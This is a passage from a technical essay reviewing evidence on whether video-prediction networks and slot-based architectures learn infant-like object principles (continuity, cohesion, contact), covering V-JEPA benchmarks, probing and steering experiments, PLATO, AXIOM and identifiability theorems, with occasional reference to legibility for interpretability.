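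This reasoning applies only to solid bodies. It gives us no reason to expect a model to divide up liquids, shadows, prices or computer code the way people do, because cohesion and contact are of little use there. A world model for the SmartVault might well represent the diamond as a lasting body because that helps it predict the video, but we can't infer from the same reasoning how it would represent a forged camera signal.

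## Whether networks trained to predict video come to represent objects

Researchers have used the violation-of-expectation method to test whether networks that learn to predict ordinary video, without having objects built in, acquire infants' principles about objects. They can also record and rewrite all of a network's internal activity, which nobody could do with an infant. The tests differ a lot in how much they can establish.

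### Three grades of evidence

The weakest grade of evidence is surprise, which here means only the size of a network's prediction error. The network predicts a video of an impossible event less accurately than a matched video of a possible one. Like an infant's longer look, this difference shows that something in the network distinguishes the two events, but it doesn't show what that something is.

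The next grade is decoding, in which a probe can read the relevant property, such as whether there is a ball behind the screen, from the network's internal activity. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) points out that this does not show that the network uses the information. A probe can also succeed by picking up something irrelevant in the videos. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) describes two checks, disturbing the timing of the videos and training a probe on random labels. If a probe still does well, it has probably found something other than physics.

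The strongest grade is control, in which researchers change the internal representation and the network's prediction changes as it should. If they shift the represented position of a hidden ball to the left, the network should predict that the ball will reappear further left. The neuron that tracked whether a product reviewer was pleased passed such a test. Control also comes closest to what Christiano and colleagues mean by "knows", since one of their criteria is that a model predicts better because of the feature.

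### Surprise in V-JEPA

The best-known results concern V-JEPA, a network that researchers at Meta trained to fill in missing parts of videos. Its encoder turns patches of video into lists of numbers. During training, the system hides large blocks of each video, and a predictor uses the rest to predict the numbers the encoder would have produced for the hidden blocks. Because the predictor doesn't have to predict pixels, it can leave out unpredictable details.

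To measure surprise, researchers give the trained network the frames up to some time t. The encoder E represents these frames, and the predictor P predicts the representation of the frames that follow. A second encoder E*, whose settings are a running average of the first one's, represents what actually followed. The surprise is the distance between the two:

S(t) = ‖P(E(past frames)) − E*(actual frames)‖₁,

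where the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. The researchers average S over each video. They count the network as correct about a pair of videos if the impossible one has the higher average, so guessing would give 50%.

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* reports results on three benchmarks for a main network trained on about two million videos of everyday activities, simple hand actions and tutorials. The network was correct on 98% of pairs in IntPhys (simple computer-generated scenes), 66% in GRASP (also simulated) and 62% in InfLevel-lab (film of real objects). On a private IntPhys test set, it did at least as well as people recruited online. VideoMAEv2, a network that predicts missing pixels instead of representations, did only slightly better than untrained networks.

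Some benchmark videos contain clues that even an untrained network's error responds to, so the fairest comparison is with untrained networks. The following averages, in percent, come from five smaller V-JEPA networks trained only on tutorials and 20 untrained ones:

| Property | Benchmark | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects do not appear or vanish | IntPhys | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| | GRASP | 70.7 | 54.1 |
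| | InfLevel-lab | 72.1 | 52.5 |
| Objects do not jump | IntPhys | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| | GRASP | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| Objects do not change course by themselves | GRASP | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| Objects fall without support | GRASP | 98.1 | 58.4 |

Vanishing and jumping both violate continuity, but so does one object passing through another, and the trained networks showed no significant gain on either benchmark that tested this. They also showed no significant gain on collisions, the only test of contact, and no benchmark tested cohesion directly. V-JEPA therefore provides evidence, at the level of surprise, for about half of the continuity principle.

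Infants start to look longer at a ball that seems to have passed through a barrier months before they start to look longer at one that has changed direction for no reason. The trained networks, by contrast, did better than untrained ones at detecting unexplained changes of direction, but not at detecting that one object had passed through another. The researchers suggest that collisions and similar interactions are rare in the training videos, and that the network receives too few frames per second to track them. The solidity and gravity tests in InfLevel-lab also depend on earlier footage that introduces the objects, and the network could not process that footage.

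For most of these tests, the researchers used whichever number of past frames gave the best score, which they compare to testing what the network can do at its best. Using a fixed number of frames lowered V-JEPA's scores slightly.

### A harder benchmark

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) replaced the simple scenes with realistic ones, in which objects stay out of sight for longer and the camera sometimes moves. Each scene comes in four versions. In one example, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick obstacle, and either changes course or rolls straight on. The two possible versions are those in which the ball changes course at the obstacle or rolls straight on along a clear path. A network that found one kind of motion harder to predict, whether or not there was an obstacle, would be right half of the time.

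The scores, in percent, were:

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos (predicts compressed video) | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 (predicts pixels) | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (answers in text) | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

The models' figures for the main set are the best of about a dozen runs with different settings, so the real gap between people and models is probably larger than it looks. People also had the harder task, because they judged each video by itself. When the predictive networks judged videos this way, they scored even closer to chance.

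Bordes and colleagues attribute much of the drop to memory, since a network that handles 16 frames at a time may no longer have the object in its input when it matters. The networks also did badly with a fixed camera, so camera motion does not explain the drop. V-JEPA 2 reached 75% on continuity with a moving camera and only 46% on solidity with a fixed one, though these subsets are small enough that such differences could be due to chance.

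The networks in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. But the scores show that a network can perform almost perfectly on IntPhys and near chance on tests of the same principles in richer scenes. That would be surprising if the network had a general expectation that objects persist.

### What the error responds to

A network's high surprise score could have causes other than the violation. Critics of the infant experiments raised the same objection about looking times, but it is easier to check in networks.

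Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, rendered a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. It then either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. They made 256 versions of the scene, and the sphere's path was the same in both settings. V-JEPA 2's average error came out as follows:

| | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
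|---|---|---|
| Above a solid platform | Possible; higher error | Impossible; lower error |
| Above an opening | Impossible; higher error | Possible; lower error |

V-JEPA 2's error was higher whenever the sphere stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. If Hristov and colleagues had tested only the opening, the model would have seemed to predict that unsupported things fall. Baillargeon's older infants, by contrast, took account of whether a box stood in the rotating screen's way.

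An engineer would want an alarm that goes off when the prediction error exceeds a fixed value. Hristov and colleagues used separate scenes to choose such a threshold. It classified clips correctly 53.9% of the time, with possible and impossible clips weighted equally, and flagged about 69% of the possible clips as impossible. In another test, clips that repeated a single frame had a higher average error than the original clips, in which things moved. Changing the colours throughout a clip lowered the error.

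These results don't explain V-JEPA's 98% on IntPhys. That benchmark has the same four-way design as its successor, so a bias toward one type of motion would have given a score of 50%. The falling sphere also tests solidity, on which V-JEPA had shown no gain. It is still reasonable to think that V-JEPA's error responds to objects that vanish or jump in simple scenes, but not that it measures physical impossibility in general.

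Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, tested whether the prediction error occurs where the violation does. They marked the patches in which the impossible video differs from the possible one, and compared the error there with the error over the whole picture. One of their networks was a small V-JEPA trained on BabyView, a collection of videos from head-mounted cameras worn by infants and young children. After 10,000 training steps, the two measures disagreed on 28.7% of 150 pairs. In 19 pairs, only the error over the whole picture correctly identified the impossible video, so the evidence came from outside the marked patches.

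That was early in training, when both measures were right less than half the time. By the end, they agreed on about 89% of pairs. A network that other researchers had trained on SAYCam, a similar collection from three children, scored about 80% on continuity over the whole picture but only 54% on the patches that mattered. A larger V-JEPA trained on internet video scored about 68% over the whole picture and 73% on those patches. So a good overall score is sometimes misleading.

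*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compared V-JEPA 2's prediction error with people's reactions to films in which an object impossibly leaves a closed hand. Across three sets of films and six ways of reading the network, the error followed the amount of motion and never the moment people had rated as surprising.

### Reading physics from inside the network

Probes avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on the prediction error. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) applied them to three video diffusion models, which generate a video by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. These models normally produce their own videos, so to get internal activity that corresponds to a benchmark video, Esmati and colleagues ran the process backwards, from the video to noise, and recorded the activity at each step.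 They then trained linear probes on this activity to tell possible videos from impossible ones, and tested the probes on held-out videos.

On single videos from IntPhys and InfLevel together, where chance is 50%, probes on the model Wan were correct about 81.3% of the time, compared with 71.4% for V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed video that the diffusion models take as input did no better than chance, so the distinction must arise inside the models. The probes' accuracy also depends on retracing the model's path closely. With 20 backward steps instead of 100, it fell from 82% to 57%, although the recovered noise still reproduced the video quite well.

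The result is evidence mostly that continuity can be decoded from the representations. InfLevel also includes solidity, but its solidity and gravity videos cannot be judged without the introductory footage, so a probe that did well on them without it would have to be using some other difference between the videos. Hristov and colleagues tested probes on IntPhys 2 using only scenes the probes had not been trained on. The best result was 57.9%, for V-JEPA 2, compared with 50.0% for probes on simple pixel statistics. Changes to a clip's appearance, such as recolouring, could be identified from the same V-JEPA 2 representations 97.7% of the time.

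A probe for "possible" gives one label to a whole clip, so even a perfect one would not identify the objects in it or show a person where a hidden ball is. Esmati and colleagues come closer to locating objects, using simple animations of a thrown ball. They could work out the ball's starting position almost perfectly from the activity of the diffusion models, and its starting velocity nearly as well. But the ball was in view, so they did not test hidden objects.

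In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained probes on every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2 to study the form in which the networks hold such information. In V-JEPA 2, the probes' accuracy at distinguishing possible from impossible videos was near chance in the early layers, jumped to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through, and declined towards the output. Probes could read an object's direction of motion starting at the same depth, and its speed much earlier.

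On the game-engine account of infants, the mind stores an object's motion once and uses it for every question about the object. Joseph and colleagues found no sign of this in the networks. The parts of the internal activity that encode direction hardly overlap with those that encode whether an event is possible. The angles between them are about 69 degrees or more (90 degrees would mean no overlap). Direction is also spread over 40 or more dimensions, and after the jump a probe can read it from patches all over the picture, not only from those that show the object. They conclude that the networks use representations specific to each task rather than a common set of physical variables.

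The lack of overlap is weaker evidence than they suggest. A network could compute "impossible" from an object's direction and store the result elsewhere, so the two need not overlap even if one depends on the other. But direction is spread over many dimensions and patches, and this is an obstacle to legibility. A person looking for one variable for "where this ball is going" would have to assemble it from dozens of pieces and know which object each piece belongs to.

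### Attempts at control

Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, reports that VideoMAE's physical judgments can be steered. Alam trained a probe on the network's layer 5, where it told possible from impossible videos with 70.1% accuracy. When Alam added enough of the probe's direction to the activity in that layer, the same probe, reading the same layer, classified every video as impossible. Subtracting it made the probe classify every video as possible. However, pushing the activity far enough along the direction that a probe measures will change the probe's output regardless of what the network does with that activity.

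Alam also finds that changes after layer 5 have no effect, and concludes that this shows where the representation is. But a change in a later layer cannot affect a probe that reads an earlier one, so the experiment is still evidence about decoding. Alam's claim about solidity also needs care. Alam describes one part of IntPhys as a test of solidity, but Esmati and colleagues and Joseph and colleagues say its three parts test permanence, constancy of shape and continuity.

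Joseph and colleagues went further in two experiments. In the first, they stopped certain parts of V-JEPA 2 from combining information across neighbouring frames. Probes could then hardly tell possible from impossible videos (51.9%, down from 78.3%), while recognition of still images suffered much less. In the second, they changed the represented direction of motion. Altering a single dimension did almost nothing, but altering all the relevant ones brought the direction to within half a degree of the target. They again judged success by decoding the direction afterwards, and did not test whether the network then predicted that the object would appear in a different place.

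Esmati and colleagues did let their changes run through to the output. They added noise to one block of a diffusion model at a time and used their probes to judge whether the generated video looked physically plausible. In Wan, noise in the early blocks reduced plausibility most, although the probes worked best on later blocks. The blocks where people can most easily read the physics are therefore not the ones that most affect the output. But adding noise only disrupts the model, whereas controlling it would require replacing one physical fact in the model with another and getting the matching video.

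None of these experiments provides evidence that moving or deleting an object in the network's internal state changes the prediction accordingly.

### A hidden ball that the predictor loses

V-JEPA 2 is the clearest case of a model that scores well without the expected structure. Xie and Alanwar showed it a ball moving in a straight line, then withheld the part of the picture that contained the ball's path, which the predictor had to fill in. They compared its prediction with the encoder's representation of two versions of the scene, one in which the ball had carried on and one in which it had vanished. This surprise test covers only the hidden region and tracks the prediction there from moment to moment.

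At first, the prediction was closer to the world with the ball than to the world without it in 92% of scenes. About a quarter of a second later, this was true in none of them. The drop was as fast or nearly as fast in two other sizes of the network. When the ball had stopped before it disappeared, the prediction of the network from the first test stayed closer to the world with the ball in 41% of scenes on average. Yet that network scores 84.2% on IntPhys, which is supposed to test whether a network represents objects as continuing to exist out of sight.

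People could read information about the hidden ball from inside the network, but the network's own predictions made almost no use of it. In another set of scenes, a box closed over the ball and moved away. For the full three and a half seconds that followed, a probe on the encoder correctly detected whether the box contained a ball in at least 91% of cases. But when the box was due to open after half a second, the same probe detected a ball in only 2% of the predictor's outputs.

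Xie and Alanwar suggest that the predictor fills a gap mainly from its surroundings at the same instant, rather than from earlier frames. When they let the ball reappear at the end of the clip, the prediction changed only for the moment just before it reappeared. A faint trace of the ball still remained throughout. When they also hid 90% of the rest of the picture, as in the network's original training, one version kept the ball for about 1.1 seconds.

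The deficit was easy to repair. After 3,000 further training steps on simple scenes with containers, the predictor expected the ball in every box that had closed over one, and its IntPhys score rose to 93.3%. However, further training without containers raised the score just as much, as did training on scenes in which nothing moved. Even training on scenes that violated continuity, with every object jumping to a random place in each frame, raised it to 88.7%. IntPhys scores are therefore poor evidence of whether these versions of the network expect hidden objects to persist.

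Cosmos, which predicts the next piece of a video from the previous ones, does better in one respect. It predicted that a ball would be in a box that had stayed still for two seconds, but not in a box that had moved. An infant who sees a toy carried off in a closed hand also has to keep track of a hidden object as its container moves.

### Objects from a child's own view

The tests described so far concern continuity or contact. For cohesion, the best evidence comes from *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. Its network, ZWM, learned from 868 hours of BabyView video, about three months of waking life. In each training example, ZWM receives one complete frame and a tenth of the patches from another frame up to 450 milliseconds later, and must predict the rest of the second frame. The complete frame shows what things look like, and the patches show how they have moved.

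Researchers can use the trained network to find objects without a probe or human labels. They shift one small patch of a single frame, such as part of a cup, and have the network predict the rest of the next frame. If it predicts that the whole cup moves with the patch and the table does not, the pixels that move are the object. This criterion is close to Spelke's definition of cohesion. On SpelkeBench, which tests whether systems can pick out bounded things regardless of their kind, ZWM did about as well as several systems trained on large numbers of hand-drawn outlines, though not as well as the best one.

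The researchers also tested ZWM on short scenes in which a hand moves one or two objects. It scored close to 100% in nearly every category, where chance was 50%. The categories included cohesion and the transfer of force from one object to another, which is part of the contact principle. The test was lenient because the network was given the new position of the hand and had to predict less than half a second ahead. The scenes did not test whether the network represents objects as persisting out of sight, and it could not have shown this because it compares only two frames.

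This evidence does not fit neatly into any of the three grades. It is more informative than a surprise score because it shows which parts of the picture the network predicts will move together. But the researchers change the network's input, not its internal state, so we still don't know whether anything inside corresponds to the cup. The network could be grouping pixels anew for each query. The researchers have made a start on this problem by finding parts of the network that consistently attend to the hand when predicting the motion of the object the hand pushes.

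### What nativists and empiricists can take from this

Meta's researchers argue that their results challenge the idea that core knowledge has to be hardwired. They are right that part of continuity can be learned. V-JEPA has no built-in list of objects, yet its prediction error rises when objects vanish or jump. Even a version trained on 128 hours of tutorials was correct on over 70% of pairs for each IntPhys property.

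The network was less like an infant than that figure suggests, because it trained on the 128 hours repeatedly, for the equivalent of 30 years of video. The type of video also mattered. A version trained only on short clips of people handling things, such as throwing or uncovering them, scored close to chance.

ZWM is a better model of a child in this respect. A version trained on 132 hours of video from one child performed about as well as the original, even when it was trained on the recordings only once and in roughly chronological order. An empiricist can reasonably take this as proof that cohesion could be learned from one child's experience. But the recordings started when the child was nine months old, long after infants begin to perceive a half-hidden rod as one object. Also, a network's ability to learn something doesn't show that infants learn it.

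The comparison between networks supports nativism more than the scores do. When the ZWM researchers trained V-JEPA 2 on the same children's videos, it did not match ZWM on the scenes with the hand, so the same experience produced different results in different learners. ZWM also did much worse when the researchers spread the hidden patches evenly over both frames, which means its performance depends partly on how the task separates appearance from motion. The researchers call their position a form of "architectural nativism", in which the network's structure, its way of learning and the procedures for reading out objects are innate, while the content comes from experience. This is much less than Spelke thinks infants start with, but more than a general learner would bring to a stream of video.

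A nativist might also point out that the networks are weakest where young infants are strong, on hidden objects and on one solid object blocking another. This would support innate principles if no plausible learner could overcome the weakness. But Xie and Alanwar overcame part of it with a little more training. In runs that used only natural video and V-JEPA's usual way of hiding blocks of the video, the network tracked a hidden moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. With a different way of hiding parts of the video, it predicted instead that the ball would stay where it was last seen. A network's predictions about a hidden object seem to depend on details of the training task that are unrelated to objects.

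This is a problem for the hope that training will favour the concept of an object because it is useful. Training rewards a network for tracking a hidden ball only if losing track of the ball makes its predictions less accurate. V-JEPA 2 could usually fill a gap from the visible surroundings, so losing track of a hidden object reduced its accuracy little. A predictor for the SmartVault that had to forecast what a camera would show after a long blackout would lose much more accuracy if it lost track of the diamond, so training would put more pressure on it to keep some representation of the diamond.

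## Building object structure into a network

Developers can design a network that has to store a scene in several separate vectors, called slots, each meant to hold one object, rather than rely on training to make the network keep track of objects. A person would know roughly where to find the ball in such a network, which is harder in one that spreads the ball's direction over 40 dimensions. But a slot may hold something other than one object, and later parts of the network may make little use of what it holds.

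### How slots divide up an image

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced a component that many later systems use. An ordinary vision network first converts an image into feature vectors, each describing a small region. The slots start as random vectors drawn from a common distribution. Slot attention then repeats three steps:

1. It scores how well each feature xᵢ matches each slot sⱼ: Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ) · q(sⱼ) / √D, where k and q are learned linear maps into a space with D dimensions.
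2. It divides each feature among the slots by a softmax, which turns scores into positive shares that add up to one: aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ), where l runs over the slots.
3. It computes a weighted mean of the features for each slot: uⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ v(xᵢ) / Σᵢ aᵢⱼ, where v is another learned map. A small learned network then uses uⱼ to update the slot.

The slots compete for features in the second step. Each feature's shares add up to one across the slots, so one slot can gain more only if the others get less.

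Suppose there are three features with the values 2, 1 and −2, and two slots, A and B, that start at 0.5 and 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the learned maps leave every number unchanged, and let each slot simply take the value of its weighted mean. The features have one dimension, so D = 1. In the first round, the feature 2 scores 2 × 0.5 = 1 with slot A and 2 × 0 = 0 with slot B, which gives A a share of e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.73. A's shares of the other two features are 0.62 and 0.27, and its new value is

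(0.73 × 2 + 0.62 × 1 + 0.27 × (−2)) / (0.73 + 0.62 + 0.27) = 0.95.

B gets the remaining shares. Three rounds go as follows:

| Round | A's share of 2 | A's share of 1 | A's share of −2 | New A | New B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.95 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 1.42 | −1.28 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 1.51 | −1.80 |

Slot A has settled near the mean of the first two features, and slot B is approaching the third. The procedure resembles k-means clustering, a standard way of sorting data points into groups around moving centres, but here the network learns which similarities matter.

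The network can learn to separate objects without labels showing what an object is. In one of Locatello and colleagues' tasks, a decoder turns each slot into its own picture and mask, then uses the masks to combine the pictures. Training reduces the difference between the combined picture and the original. On computer-generated scenes with up to six simple solids, the resulting groups of pixels scored 98.8 for agreement with the true objects, where 100 is perfect. When an ordinary network without competition produced the slots, the score was 60.4.

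Locatello and colleagues compare slots to object files because any slot can hold any object and all slots share the same format. But an object file follows one object through time, whereas the original slot attention works on a single still image. It also groups regions by learned similarity, while three-month-olds rely mostly on motion and make little use of colour.

Video requires a further step, because the order of the slots can change from one frame to the next. The system in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) therefore starts the slots for each frame from their final values in the previous one. This encourages a slot to stay with its object but does not implement the continuity principle. The weights in the third step always add to one, so a slot whose object has gone behind a screen still receives an average of whatever is in view. Developers must also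 set the number of slots in advance.

### PLATO: learning physics from ready-made objects

In *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022) gave their system, PLATO, the true outline of every object in every frame and a record of which outlines belonged to the same object over time. PLATO therefore didn't have to find the objects itself. One network compressed each outlined object into 16 numbers. Another used each object's history and its interactions with the other objects to predict that object's numbers in the next frame.

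The researchers trained PLATO on up to 300,000 computer-generated videos of objects rolling, falling and colliding. They then compared its prediction error on possible and impossible events. They made the impossible videos by splicing together possible ones. Both kinds therefore contained the same pairs of neighbouring frames, so a system could not succeed just by detecting a sudden jump.

For comparison, they built a "flat" version that stored the whole scene in one vector of 128 numbers, as many as PLATO had for eight objects. Its predictor had about four million more adjustable parameters than PLATO's. The following figures are the percentages of cases in which the impossible videos produced the higher error, with 50% expected by chance:

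| Concept | PLATO | Flat version |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | 89 | 71 |
| Objects change direction only for a reason | 73 | 69 |
| Objects persist when hidden | 68 | 51 |
| Solidity | 72 | 50 |
| Objects keep their properties | 66 | 49 |

The flat version's two best scores also varied widely between training runs. PLATO needed little data, averaging about 75% over the five concepts after the equivalent of 28 hours of video. It also did well on another team's videos without further training. In one set, based on Baillargeon's rotating screen, it got about 97% of pairs right.

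These results are good evidence that object structure helps a network learn physics, but they don't show how a network could get that structure. PLATO was given outlines that marked which pixels belonged together and tracking that identified each object after a disappearance, so much of cohesion and continuity was supplied before learning began. This information was not enough by itself, since an untrained PLATO showed no effect. But the flat version had no separate records for attaching identities to objects, so the comparison can't show how much of PLATO's advantage came from the tracking and how much from computing object by object.

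Piloto and colleagues also mention preliminary work in which the flat version came much closer to PLATO when the training videos were more like the test videos. The structure may therefore matter most when a network has to apply what it learned to unfamiliar events. As for legibility, a person could tell which 16 numbers described the ball, but would still have to work out what they meant.

### AXIOM: stating the priors openly

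*AXIOM* (2025) describes a game-playing system whose variables have meanings from the start. It cites Spelke's and Leslie's work on infants in support of its priors about objects. The system has four parts:

- The first explains the pixels as a set of coloured blobs, each with a position and a size.
- The second sorts the blobs into types by colour and shape.
- The third describes motion with a growing collection of simple patterns, such as a ball in free flight.
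- The fourth predicts which pattern an object will follow next, based on things like its type, the player's action and the nearest other object.

The first and last of these resemble Spelke's principles. A blob has a single position, so it moves as a whole, much as cohesion requires. The fourth part uses only the nearest object, which is a looser version of the contact principle, since the system has to learn how close two objects must be before one affects the other. A variant in which the researchers fixed this distance themselves earned more reward in nine of ten games, but they had to adjust the distance for individual games.

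The researchers compared AXIOM with two neural-network systems, BBF and DreamerV3, after 10,000 steps in each game. AXIOM had the highest average reward in six of the ten games, often by a wide margin. In Hunt, it earned 206, while the others earned 4 and 6. It tied with one of them in two games and came last in the other two, Cross and Drive. AXIOM had at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 420 million for DreamerV3. However, the researchers designed the games themselves, and AXIOM's priors suit their single-coloured, seldom interacting shapes very well. The researchers name the need to engineer these priors by hand as the main limitation.

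AXIOM also shows how legibility can help people fix a system. When the researchers changed the objects' colours halfway through a game, the system treated the recoloured objects as new types and had to relearn how they behaved. Because the researchers could see why this happened, they could set the system to identify objects by shape alone, which restored its performance. With a network of unlabelled variables, they would first have had to find which ones encoded colour.

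### When a learner can recover the true objects

AXIOM's designers chose the variables. A network that has to find them itself faces a problem that more data cannot solve. Suppose an image depends on two independent quantities, such as a ball's height and its brightness, and that both follow the same bell curve. A learner could instead use their sum and difference, suitably scaled. These are also independent, follow the same bell curve and generate exactly the same images, so the images give the learner no reason to prefer height and brightness.

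Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general version of this. For any two or more independent variables with a probability density, there are infinitely many alternative sets that have the same distribution but mix all the original variables. A learner can't tell from unlabeled data which set is the true one. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and that they could not identify the good models without labels.

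A learner therefore needs further assumptions. An identifiability theorem guarantees that, under stated assumptions, a learner recovers the true variables up to harmless relabelling. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, proved the first such theorem for objects. They suppose that a function f renders an image from the true variables, which come in groups z₁, …, z_K, one for each object. The function has to meet two conditions:

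- **Compositionality.** Each pixel depends on at most one object's variables.
- **Irreducibility.** However one splits an object's pixels into two sets S and S′, the sets share information: rank J(S ∪ S′) < rank J(S) + rank J(S′).

J(S) is the matrix of derivatives describing how the pixels in S respond to small changes in the variables, and its rank is the number of independent ways those pixels can change. If the variables are a ball's height, sideways position and size, the left half of its image can change in three independent ways, and so can the right half. The two halves together can still change in only three ways, because the same variables control both, whereas two separate balls could change in six.

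The theorem applies to a model that reconstructs every image exactly, has no more variables than the true scene, and has a decoder in which each pixel depends on at most one slot. It guarantees that each slot contains the variables of exactly one object. If a slot fully covered the pixels of two objects, the model would not have enough variables to represent the whole scene. It would have to spread the information for some pixels over several slots, which the decoder doesn't allow. The guarantee holds even when objects are statistically dependent, such as when the presence of a coffee cup makes a table more likely.

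A reflection breaks compositionality because one pixel then depends on two objects. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) replaces compositionality with a weaker condition based on how variables interact. Two variables have no interaction if they never affect the same pixel. They have at most a first-order interaction if both can affect a pixel but neither changes the other's effect, as in z₁ + z₂, where the derivative ∂²f/∂z₁∂z₂ is zero. In z₁ × z₂, each variable changes the other's effect, so the interaction is second-order. Higher orders are defined the same way, using higher derivatives.

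Interaction asymmetry means that, for some number n, variables of different objects interact at order n at most, but however one object's variables are split into two groups, those groups interact at an order above n. For example, the front half of a car can't move without the back half if the car is to remain a car, but the car can move without changing the structure of the street. The researchers proved that a model can recover the objects for n = 0, 1 and 2, under further technical assumptions, and they expect the same for higher n. The 2023 conditions are the case n = 0.

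These theorems also bear on whether a slot keeps its meaning in unfamiliar scenes. In *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) proved that models meeting certain conditions generalise to new combinations of familiar objects. A person who had learned to read the slot for a diamond when it was beside a lamp could then read it when the diamond was beside a vase. But developers have to make both the encoder and the decoder behave as the theory requires on combinations absent from the training data, and Brady and colleagues did not address that practical problem.

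### How far the likeness to cohesion and contact goes

Irreducibility resembles cohesion because the parts of a cohesive object move together, so each part carries information about the others. Brady and colleagues link their definition to Spelke's objects for this reason. They also note that shared colour or texture could play the same role, although young infants make little use of either to divide a scene. Unlike cohesion, which requires an unbroken chain of surface points, irreducibility doesn't require an object's pixels to be next to each other, so two distant lights controlled by one switch could count as a single object.

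Under Spelke's principles, a horse and its rider are one body while they move together. Under the theory, they are two objects if the function that renders the scenes has separate variables for each. The theory's count depends on how the scene could vary, but an infant has to rely on how the horse and rider are moving.

The contact principle limits how objects affect each other's motion over time, whereas interaction asymmetry, as the theorems apply it to visual scenes, limits how one object's variables combine with another's to produce an image. When one billiard ball strikes another, their positions in each frame are just values of variables, so the collision need not count as an interaction under interaction asymmetry. A cylinder reflected in a distant cube does count as one, although the two don't touch.

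These theorems apply to one image at a time, so nothing in them corresponds to continuity. They also require the image to determine every variable, so they don't cover an object that is completely hidden or a diamond behind a faked camera image.

Even where the theorems apply, they don't guarantee that a person can read the slots. Each slot encodes one object's variables, but the encoding could be any invertible function of them. A person would know that the slot describes a single object but would still have to work out how it encodes the object's position or colour.

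### What the structure costs in natural scenes

Photographs are much harder to divide into objects than pictures of simple solids. Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026), in *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, tested DINOSAUR, which applies slot attention to features from a large pretrained vision network. For agreement with the objects people had outlined in everyday photographs, it scored 39.9 with seven slots and 20.3 with 35. A chair can be one object, or a back, a seat and four legs, and training a network to reconstruct its input does not favor the division people would choose.

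Adding a second level of slots for parts did not solve the problem. One version looked for objects first, and another started with parts. By a standard test of overlap, they found only about 2% of the parts that people had labeled. In the few cases where a version found both a part and its parent object, it almost always matched them correctly.

Slots can also stop corresponding to separate objects. *Object-Centric Pretraining via Target Encoder Bootstrapping* (2025) describes this problem, called slot collapse, as the main way slot-based models fail.

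Another approach is to find the objects first with a general segmentation model, trained to outline objects of any kind. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) compared two such models with slot methods on artificial scenes containing up to 23 realistic objects. On one measure, how closely the outlines fitted the objects, the segmentation models scored 63.8 and 69.7 without training on scenes of that kind, while the best slot method scored 29.9 with such training. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that researchers have largely achieved the goal of separating objects and should now study what that separation is useful for.

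Human outlines have an advantage for legibility because a model that learns from them also learns which divisions people care about. Such a segmentation model could supply a system like PLATO with the outlines it needs. But it outlines what is visible in a picture, so it does not by itself keep track of an object behind a screen. Its outlines also don't show how a separate predictive model represents the scene.

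The loss in capability is clearest when a language model has to answer questions about images. In *Lost in the Slots*, Dev, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) connected language models of several sizes either to slots or to the dense features the slots were made from. Dense features describe each image patch separately, without grouping the patches into objects. In one test, the model had to locate the object a phrase described. With a 3-billion-parameter model, dense features scored 59.3 and the best slots 35.7. With 7 billion parameters, the scores were 69.5 and 41.4, so the gap was wider with the larger model.

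Dev and colleagues say that slots did worse in every setting, but their results include exceptions. On CV-Bench, a set of visual questions, the best slots scored 46.7 with the smallest language model, compared with 44.3 for dense features. With the largest model, the best slots scored 60.8 and dense features scored 63.8. Slots may therefore help a weak model that can't organise the features itself, but hold back a stronger one that can.

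Raising the number of slots from 7 to 144 made little difference, so having too few slots does not explain the gap. One experiment tested whether the slots were losing information by replacing each one with the average of the dense features in the region it covered. For one slot method, this improved the recognition of object categories from 49.1% to 61.2%, so the loss came from how the slots encoded the regions. It made no difference for another method. A better encoding might therefore recover some of the lost capability.

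Dense features also contain information about objects. A simple probe used them to judge whether two patches belonged to the same object, and it was more accurate than the slots. The comparison favours the dense features somewhat, because the probe learned from human-labelled objects, whereas the slots formed without labels. Still, the result means a developer who wants a legible division into objects may not need to build one in.

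### Do models without core knowledge stay brittle?

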